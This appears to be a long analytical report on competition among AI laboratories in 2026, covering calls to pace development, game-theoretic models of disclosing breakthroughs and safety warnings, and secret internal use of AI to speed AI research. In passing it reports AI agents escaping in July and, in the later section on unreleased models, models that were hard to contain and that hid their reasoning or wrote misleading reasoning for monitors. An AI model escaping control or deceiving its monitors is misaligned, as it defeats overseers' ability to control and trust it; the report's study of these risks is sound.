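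### What developers asked for in 2026

Six months after Davos, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that automate AI research. The letter acknowledged that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace development. An early count listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) described the letter as being about the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary.

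One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In *Racing to Ruin*, this kind of shared confidence allows a firm to stop first. But signing a letter takes little effort, and somebody at a company that intended to keep racing could sign it too, so a signature is much weaker evidence of a company's intentions than a visible stop.

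Even a pause can be hard to interpret from outside. OpenAI paused some of its work after the agents' escape in July. Axios reported that the company had paused its own model training, while its September article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier-model development. A rival deciding whether to pause too would want to know which parts had stopped and for how long.

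On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He didn't want to halt training or technical progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful for safety research. In the pacing model's terms, he was claiming that g is now high enough to make waiting worthwhile.

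Amodei proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would require government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

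Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives them a similar role. In the model, however, they help only if rivals quickly learn what they find. An evaluator who reports privately to a company's management may improve the company's safety practices, but gives competitors no reason to slow down. Evaluators could tell rivals that a company had kept its promise without revealing how good its internal models were. That would avoid most of the harm that visibility causes in the 2013 model.

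Some critics doubted that the most important rival would ever stop. A few days before Amodei's essay, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In *Racing to Ruin*'s terms, Bessent had very low trust, which better monitoring can't fully make up for. In the paper's example, even if news is instantaneous, a firm will stop first only if it sees at least about a 5% chance that its rival is rational. But if Bessent is merely unsure whether China would respond to a slowdown, a way to verify a slowdown could change his conclusion.

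President Trump also rejected the warnings, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubted the companies, writing that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This objection is particularly serious because audits are one of the few ways a rival could confirm that a company had slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics of government intervention who worry instead that it would mainly protect the profits of today's leading developers.

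A search for new methods is also much easier to hide than a large training run. Hassabis said at Davos that AI might need "one or two missing ingredients" to reach the highest level of scientific creativity, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. If a pause covered only large training runs, laboratories could keep looking for those ingredients in secret while the supply of chips grew. Whoever found one could make a sudden jump as soon as the pause ended. Evaluators might foresee such a jump if companies gave them real access to their algorithms as well as their models.

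## When news of a breakthrough speeds up rivals

Developers find it easier to hold back when they can confirm that a rival has slowed down, but news of a rival's breakthrough can speed them up. A laboratory may work harder to match the breakthrough even if the rival reveals nothing about how it was done.

### What a rival learns from the bare fact

Suppose Birch, the larger of the two invented laboratories, is deciding whether to search for a training method that may not exist. Its researchers put the chance that it exists at 20%. A year's search would cost 10 and, if the method exists, would have a 50% chance of finding it. The method would be worth 60. The expected return is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6, which is less than the cost, so Birch doesn't search. Then Alder demonstrates a model that could hardly work without such a method. Birch's researchers now take its existence as certain, which raises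 the expected return to 0.5 × 60 = 30, three times the cost of the search.

The news also changes how Birch reacts to failure. Without it, a fruitless year would lower the researchers' estimate from 20% to 11%, and managers would have good reason to cancel the project. Once Birch knows the breakthrough is possible, a fruitless year means only that its team hasn't found the method yet, so managers are more likely to keep funding the project. An announcement can also direct effort by showing which of many possible goals is within reach.

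All this shortens the time a method stays secret. The earlier example had five routes by which a method might get out, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, and the secret lasted about five months on average. If news of Alder's success quadruples the rate of independent rediscovery, the total rate rises from 2.5 to 4 a year and the average falls to three months, even though the news reveals nothing about the method itself.

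News of a breakthrough speeds up rivals more if they had doubted it was possible. If Birch's researchers had already put the chance at 90%, Birch would have been searching anyway. News that a somewhat larger language model is somewhat better probably changes few plans, but news that an entirely new kind of AI works could change many.

### What followed the Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. The flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of video software that automated tests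 had hit five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic published test scores but no training method. It gave competitors one useful hint by attributing the model's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A competitor could conclude that it didn't need a special cybersecurity programme and that its own next general-purpose model might have similar skills. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long.

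A week later OpenAI expanded its programme that gives security professionals access to less restricted models, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) wrote that this appeared to be OpenAI's "answer to Claude Mythos". The timing suggests this, but the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention Mythos, and the programme had begun in February.

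OpenAI then released a stronger general model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April. That wasn't a reaction to Mythos either, at least in its main features. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported in late March that OpenAI had finished the first phase of training the model, then codenamed Spud, and was closing its video app Sora partly to free computing power for it. The training run came before the Mythos announcement, though the announcement could have affected the release date or the final safety checks.

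OpenAI was responding to Anthropic more broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), its executives had called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", and had shifted their strategy towards business customers. This is better evidence that a rival's success can redirect a company, but that success was largely commercial and visible to everybody, so it is little guide to the effect of announcing a model that outsiders can't use.

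Chinese observers drew opposite conclusions about China's prospects. A commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* argued that keeping the best models private would make it harder for laboratories that were behind to catch up, because they couldn't train on the models' answers or study how the models solved problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai was predicting that China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Fable was by then the model to match, though Z.ai would presumably have been building stronger models whatever Anthropic announced.

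### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The second episode of 2026 is more informative because the company that reacted explained its reasons. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians hadn't known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

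OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that on 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by the performance of a new internal model, they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Nearly 100 AI agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group with about 10,000 agents running at once proved that a flow with a smooth force applied to it can break down.

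The rumour was wrong. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after it had finished. Its announcement came 12 hours after Buckmaster's, according to Quanta Magazine.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the rumour affected when the work began, since companies rarely say that a rumour prompted their work. The account also suggests that the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to commit a huge amount of computing power at once but did little to direct the search, because the company tried every open Millennium problem and told some agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because its agents had succeeded with Euler.

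It is much harder to say how long OpenAI would have waited without the rumour. The new model had been in training since 28 August and was doing unusually well at mathematics, so the company might have tried it on famous problems within weeks anyway. OpenAI may also have received more than a rumour. It said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the outsiders' work before publication, and that the proofs differed significantly. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the outsiders' use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described this as a question of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools for unpublished work.

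Similar results at nearly the same time don't always mean that one laboratory prompted the other, since laboratories can make the same discovery independently. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on the same Monday in October that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain hard problems.

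The exaggeration in the September rumour matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a competitor that overestimates a rival's capability may invest too much in its own and so increase the risk. Military planners sometimes try to provoke this reaction. *Selective Disclosure*, a study by the American defence think tank CSBA, describes revealing a weapon to make an adversary spend money on defences against it. Secrecy allows such mistakes because the people who know the truth have reasons not to correct them.

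People may also share less after seeing a rumour attract a much larger competitor. According to a summary of his comments on the website The Dreamers, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers might stop telling others which problems they were working on.

### Why an advanced laboratory might not warn anyone

Ding models what happens when the news is a safety warning. Laboratory A tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous capability. Only A knows whether it has found anything, how advanced its research is, and how much work it would take to prepare a warning, such as removing details that attackers could use. A can't fake a finding. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also reaches a competitor, B, which then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates.

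Company A's warning proves that the danger is real without revealing how advanced A's project is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so company B can guess that A is far along. If A has reached a milestone that B could still match, B gains more from hurrying. However, the confirmed danger also makes hurrying riskier for B, because an accident would hurt both companies.

Suppose B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't, and loses 4 either way, including the extra risk. B then breaks even when it thinks there is a 40% chance that A is advanced, a threshold Ding calls u (u = 0.4). Suppose also that 60% of dangerous findings occur in advanced laboratories (q = 0.6). If B saw a dangerous finding chosen at random, it would accelerate, because 60% is above its threshold.

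B doesn't see a random one, because A decides whether to publish. Let a warning be worth b = 1.4 to A. If B accelerates, A loses K_H = 2 if it is advanced and K_L = 1 if it isn't, since an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C = 5. If B accelerates after a share x of warnings, A publishes whenever its cost is below b − Kx, which happens with probability

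(b − Kx)/C,

where K is K_H or K_L. The results for three values of x are:

| B accelerates after | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | B would rather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 28% | 28% | 60% | Accelerate |
| Half of warnings | 8% | 18% | 40% | Either |
| All warnings | 0% | 8% | 0% | Keep to its schedule |

If B never reacted, warnings would be such a good sign of progress that it ought to react. If it always reacted, every advanced laboratory would keep quiet, and B would be chasing laboratories that weren't ahead. The only stable result is in the middle row. Ding's formula for it is

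x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8, so x = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5.

Of 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced laboratories make 600 and report 48, while other laboratories make 400 and report 72. Defenders therefore hear about 120 findings, compared with 280 if B never reacted. B believes every warning about the danger but gives it less weight as evidence of progress, because it knows that the laboratories with the most to lose tend to stay silent.

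Ding gets similar results without having B choose at random after each warning. In that version, possible competitors differ in how much acceleration would cost them, so some speed up and others don't.

If a warning is worth no more to A than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because each laboratory expects B to treat any warning as proof of a breakthrough. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, since the less advanced laboratories would gain from warning under a wider range of reactions by B than the more advanced ones would.

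In Ding's model, B hurries because it might lose a market, but never learns that something it thought impossible can be done. The model therefore probably understates how much a warning about a new capability would speed up rivals. It also leaves out the test scores that Anthropic published with its warning about Mythos. Even if that announcement did speed up a rival, it's impossible to tell from the record what the rival inferred from the warning and what it read in the scores.

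### When rewards for warnings backfire

If laboratories report only 12% of dangerous findings, a subsidy could reward them for reporting more. In the model, the subsidy raises b and both kinds of laboratory report more, but B also accelerates after a larger share of warnings.

The effect on safety depends on how the two responses compare. In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders who act on a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a competitor that accelerates raises it by 4. With those figures, the worked example gives, for every 1,000 dangerous findings:

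| Value of a warning to A (b) | Warnings | Times B accelerates | Change in expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 15 | −1.2 |
| 1.05 | 90 | 34 | −1.35 |
| 1.4 | 120 | 60 | −1.2 |
| 2.1 | 180 | 135 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 240 | 240 | +2.4 |

Doubling b from 1.4 to 2.8 doubles the number of warnings but quadruples the number of accelerations. When b is above 2.1, the warnings do more harm than good.

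A regulator could easily miss this. In every row, 40% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, because B's behaviour adjusts until it is indifferent. Somebody who checked only that the reports were accurate, and that they came from the same mix of laboratories as before, would see a successful policy. To see the problem, the regulator would have to look at what competitors did after each warning. (If competitors' costs vary, the share from advanced laboratories rises a little with the subsidy.)

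More reassuringly, Ding also proves that warnings reduce the risk of an accident on average, even though they speed up B, if A's only gain from them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt A too. Preparing a warning takes resources and may shrink A's lead, so A will publish only if it expects the defenders' response to reduce the risk by more than B's acceleration raises it.

In the worked example, that motive can explain a b of at most 0.75. A laboratory that isn't advanced loses 1 when B accelerates. If all of that loss comes from the 4-percentage-point rise in accident risk, an accident costs A 25, and a 3-percentage-point reduction is worth 0.75. The best value in the table is 1.05, so a small outside reward would help, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others, but a large reward would not.

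Outside rewards such as publicity or legal protection would weaken the guarantee, just as a government reward would. So would a warning that mostly protected A's own users while B's acceleration endangered everyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. If he was right that Anthropic gained publicity from the announcement, its willingness to publish no longer proves that the warning made an accident less likely. That wouldn't mean the warning made one more likely, since the example still shows a benefit when b is 1.4, and nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real laboratory.

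### Telling defenders in private

A laboratory could instead report its finding confidentially to the people who can fix the problem. If B never finds out, it has no reason to change its schedule. In the example, a perfectly secret channel worth the same 1.4 to A would raise the reporting rate to 28% for both kinds of laboratory without causing any acceleration.

A private channel would probably reach fewer defenders, which makes it worth less to A. Suppose a private report is worth 1.2, a public warning is still worth 1.4, and A can choose between them. Ding's formulas then give, for every 1,000 dangerous findings:

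| | Public warnings only | Public and private channels |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 120 | 173 |
| Private reports | 0 | 75 |
| Times B accelerates | 60 | 17 |

Adding a private channel doubles the number of reports and cuts the number of accelerations by more than two-thirds. Only advanced laboratories use the private channel, and about half of those that report still do so publicly. If they all reported privately, B would learn to ignore public warnings, and the advanced laboratories would then prefer to warn publicly because public warnings reach more widely. In Ding's own numerical example, adding a private channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

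This result depends on keeping the reports secret, and the Navier–Stokes episode suggests that may be hard. The outsiders hadn't published anything, yet OpenAI heard an exaggerated account of their work. Defenders may also be competitors. Google, for example, was one of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos and makes its own frontier models, so a private warning to the companies best placed to fix the world's software could directly inform a rival.

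### When an announcement discourages rivals

News of a breakthrough can also lead a competitor to give up. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms competing for a patent. The first to make two breakthroughs wins it, and the other gets nothing. Each firm chooses how much effort to put in, which sets its chance of a breakthrough at any moment, and its costs rise with the square of that effort.

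When each firm knows the other's position, its best level of effort follows from the model's equations. With the prize and the cost of effort both set to 1, and firms that care about the future as much as the present, the levels are:

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm with no breakthrough works about 30% less hard if its rival has had one. A firm that has already had one breakthrough works about 75% harder if its rival has too, because the next breakthrough will decide the race.

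Kocourek then lets firms keep their progress private or prove it without revealing the method, for example by launching a rocket or showing a video of a working prototype. A firm that announces its first breakthrough hopes that its rival is still behind and will be discouraged. If the rival has secretly caught up, the announcement leads it to try harder. The rival also now knows that the two are level, while the firm that made the announcement does not, and the rival has no reason to reveal it.

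Firms therefore announce at once only when breakthroughs are slow and difficult, because the rival is then likely to stay behind for a long time. If breakthroughs come easily, neither firm ever announces. When the difficulty is in between, each firm would like the other to announce first. A later version, by Kocourek and Kováč (2026), examines when an announcement makes a rival stop its research. Shao and colleagues (2026) study milestones that encourage the rival by showing that a project is feasible, but also discourage it by showing that the leader is further ahead. According to Ding, Shao and colleagues find that firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger.

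In other industries, news of a competitor's success can either encourage or discourage rivals. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials and found that drug companies' research was deterred when strong competitors announced success and encouraged when weak ones did. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, also argue that a leader can discourage a follower by announcing a pending patent.

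According to Ding, if developer A's progress makes catching up more valuable to rival B, because B can still win part of the market, news of that progress leads B to accelerate. If A's lead is insurmountable, the same news makes B's investment less worthwhile, and advanced laboratories become the most eager to disclose their progress.

Whether a rival can challenge an AI developer's lead can depend on which of them has more computing power. If Alder announces that it has found the tenfold method, Birch has a strong reason to look for it too, because using it on Birch's larger cluster would put Birch back in the lead. If Birch makes the announcement, Alder could reach only a quarter of Birch's score with the same method, and might reasonably work on something else.

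The largest developers seem more likely to try to catch up after a rival's breakthrough than to give up. They have enough computing power to use one another's ideas, and rivals have often matched new models within months. Unlike the loser of a patent race, the company in second place can also still sell its product. A smaller developer is easier to discourage, unless it expects the missing idea to need very little computing power.

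## Secret use of AI inside a laboratory to speed up AI research

A laboratory can use a new model in its own research before rivals know the model exists and can react. If the model can write code and plan experiments, it can help researchers find better algorithms, which produce a better model to help with the next round of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the trend goes far enough, an AI could design and build its own successor without human help. The company calls this *recursive self-improvement* and writes that "we are not there yet."

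A laboratory can run this loop without releasing a model, so progress could speed up for months before anyone outside noticed. The size of the surprise would depend on how fast the loop runs and how long the models stay hidden.

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and uses AI to do all its research. An algorithm that doubles the efficiency of each chip lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency.

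A common model writes this as

growth rate of A = R / A^β,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. For growth to stay steady, R has to rise in step with A^β, so each doubling of R supports 1/β doublings of A. Call that number r. If AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

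| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

A 16-fold gain takes 15 years in the top row and about two and a half years in the bottom row. The formula for the bottom row implies an infinite number of doublings within 41 months, but real progress would reach some limit first.

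The main objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms can let a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, but they still share the same chips for testing their ideas. If research effort depends equally on labour and on experiments, doubling the labour raises effort by only about 41%, so r has to be above 2, not 1, for the loop to accelerate. A laboratory that also serves millions of customers could move some of its chips to research, but that is a one-off gain.

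The objection is weaker if AI gets better at choosing experiments. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result has, in effect, twice as much computing power.

### Whether AI can choose good experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill separately from coding. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The tested model then planned the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The eight problems covered subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

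Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it took 14 months to double.

The quality of the models' final results has risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no acceleration. So models have mostly become quicker at reaching a good solution, and have improved less at going beyond it.

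They also stayed close to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, and 40 hours on one chip is not much time to invent something. A lack of new ideas could be an important limit on the loop, since a sudden jump may need one. But the results on these eight problems may be weak evidence about the strongest private models, because an unreleased version of Claude has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

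A more serious worry is that the problems came with quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. The humans had been able to see their scores, however, and with only four problems the drop could be chance. The strongest human experts also checked how much results varied by luck before believing a small improvement, which the models rarely did. Nobody had to decide which problems were worth working on, though doing this well is a large part of being a good researcher.

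Jaffe and Sherburn then worked out what their trend would mean for the feedback loop. They started from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. In that paper's model, AI can speed up algorithmic progress by itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 17%. The gains companies have reported imply only about 9%.

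But that 9% leaves out the gain from better experiments. On the *TasteVal* trend, each extra point also makes computing power for experiments go about 16% further. Including this gain, the loop would sustain itself over most of the paper's range of assumptions, provided that AI directed every experiment and the laboratory spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

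Jaffe and Sherburn put the same trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, the chance that choosing better experiments and problems would alone be enough to set off ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call both exercises naive extrapolations. Both assume that a trend measured on single chips also holds in a laboratory that runs huge experiments in parallel, and that choosing problems improves as fast as choosing experiments.

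### How much AI speeds up research today

OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, simultaneously published an essay calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

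The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had staff working inside the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

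The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| Measure of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

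The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Globaia adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found that AI was mainly helping human researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. That is well short of the full automation that Jaffe and Sherburn assume in their calculation.

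Faster AI progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace without any feedback loop, and an outsider who saw only the scores would have trouble telling whether a new method or a feedback loop was responsible.

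Other measures of the speedup are worse. Companies sometimes report how much more code their staff produce with AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that this exaggerates the gain, though not all of his colleagues agree. Researchers may test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If they spend half their time on essential work other than coding, even instant, free coding would only double their output.

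Employee surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to state its own view of the speed-up, with a precise definition, and ideally to have a third party do the surveys.

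### How hidden progress becomes a disclosure jump

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a laboratory keeps up with that pace but stops releasing models for six months. Its next release then brings 7 points of progress at once. If AI research had tripled the pace in secret, the release would bring 21 points. The tripling is an illustration, not a forecast, and so is the middle row of this table, although METR's estimate for Anthropic isn't far from it:

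| Pace inside the laboratory | Hidden for 3 months | Hidden for 6 months | Hidden for 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Three times as fast | 10.5 | 21 | 31.5 |

Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range almost 7 points wide. A 7-point jump would be noticeable but not extraordinary, while a 21-point jump would equal a year and a half of ordinary progress.

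The public sees a sudden jump in capability if a laboratory stops releasing models for a while and then catches up, or if a leak reveals what it has. Faster internal progress makes the jump larger in either case, though it could look gradual to the laboratory's own staff. A long delay before release doesn't cause a jump by itself. If a laboratory released every model six months late, the public would still see smooth progress, only later.

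Rivals may be surprised as well. If two laboratories start level and one doubles its pace with a private model that the other can't match, it gains six months of ordinary progress on its rival every six months. The rival wouldn't see this lead until the next release. In practice, the leading developers all use AI in their research, so the difference between them is probably smaller.

### How long laboratories keep models in-house

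Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. The guess appears in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which gives no data for it.

In known cases, the lag between training a model and making it public varies a lot. It was a year for Gopher, while GPT-5.5 came out about a month after OpenAI finished the first phase of its training. Announcing a model is enough to end secrecy about its capabilities, even without a general release, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

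It is also unclear when to start measuring the lag. OpenAI began using a model on the Navier–Stokes problem when it had been in training for only a few days. Measuring from the end of training would miss this use, and some of the most useful internal work might happen during training.

*TasteVal* dates models by their public release, so its results give a rough idea of how large an advantage such a lag could hide. If the efficiency of AI's experiments doubles every three months, a laboratory's private model that is six months ahead of the best public one would be four times as efficient. The confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of about 2.3 to 12 times. Nobody outside the laboratories can check whether the trend holds for private models.

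More recent reporting suggests that the gap may be growing. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. In internal tests, the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

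The companies and outside researchers have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that stronger models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

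The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some evidence is public. An unreleased model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

If safety concerns keep models in-house, the delay before public release will grow just as those models become most useful for research. Withholding a dangerous model from the public protects people from misuse, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model to help build a stronger one.

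### Whether a laboratory would hide a research boom

A company that found its AI was rapidly speeding up research would have several reasons to keep quiet. Rivals might redouble their efforts, and a worried government might shut the work down or take it over. Foreign spies would have a better idea of what to steal. The company might also be less interested in customers, because using its best model for research would be worth more to it than selling it as a product.

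The usual reply is that companies can't afford to keep a model secret for internal use. They need ever more computing power, which is very expensive, and the money comes from customers and from investors who want growth. A secret model earns nothing directly, and a competitor can take the market by releasing a slightly weaker one. Public success also helps a company hire.

This reply is strong for a company that hides everything, but a company can sell its previous model and keep the newest for itself. Customers may not mind if no competitor offers them anything better. The company could also tell investors in confidence, and private money has paid for very large projects before, such as the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money. Competition is probably the best safeguard, since a company can withhold its best model only as long as its second best still sells. That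 pressure would be much weaker if all the leading laboratories withheld their best models for safety reasons at the same time.

Secrecy might fail for other reasons. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and foreign intelligence agencies would be watching closely. A company might need its customers' interactions to train better models. Employees also talk to outsiders, and Mills's two dozen sources show that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't managed to keep even the existence of their strongest models secret.

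AI workers could make leaks less likely. A company can monitor everything they do, erase their memories and keep them from contacting anyone outside. If a few senior researchers directed thousands of AI agents, few people would know the full extent of the work. Other staff could continue their ordinary work, using AI assistants that told them only what they were cleared to know.

An employee who spoke out might not be believed, because people have heard a lot of exaggerated claims about AI. Aerial photographs wouldn't settle the matter, since a data centre looks the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company's customers use. A completely secret boom still seems unlikely, given how many people would have to stay silent or go unnoticed. A boom that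 outsiders suspect but can't measure is much easier to imagine.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

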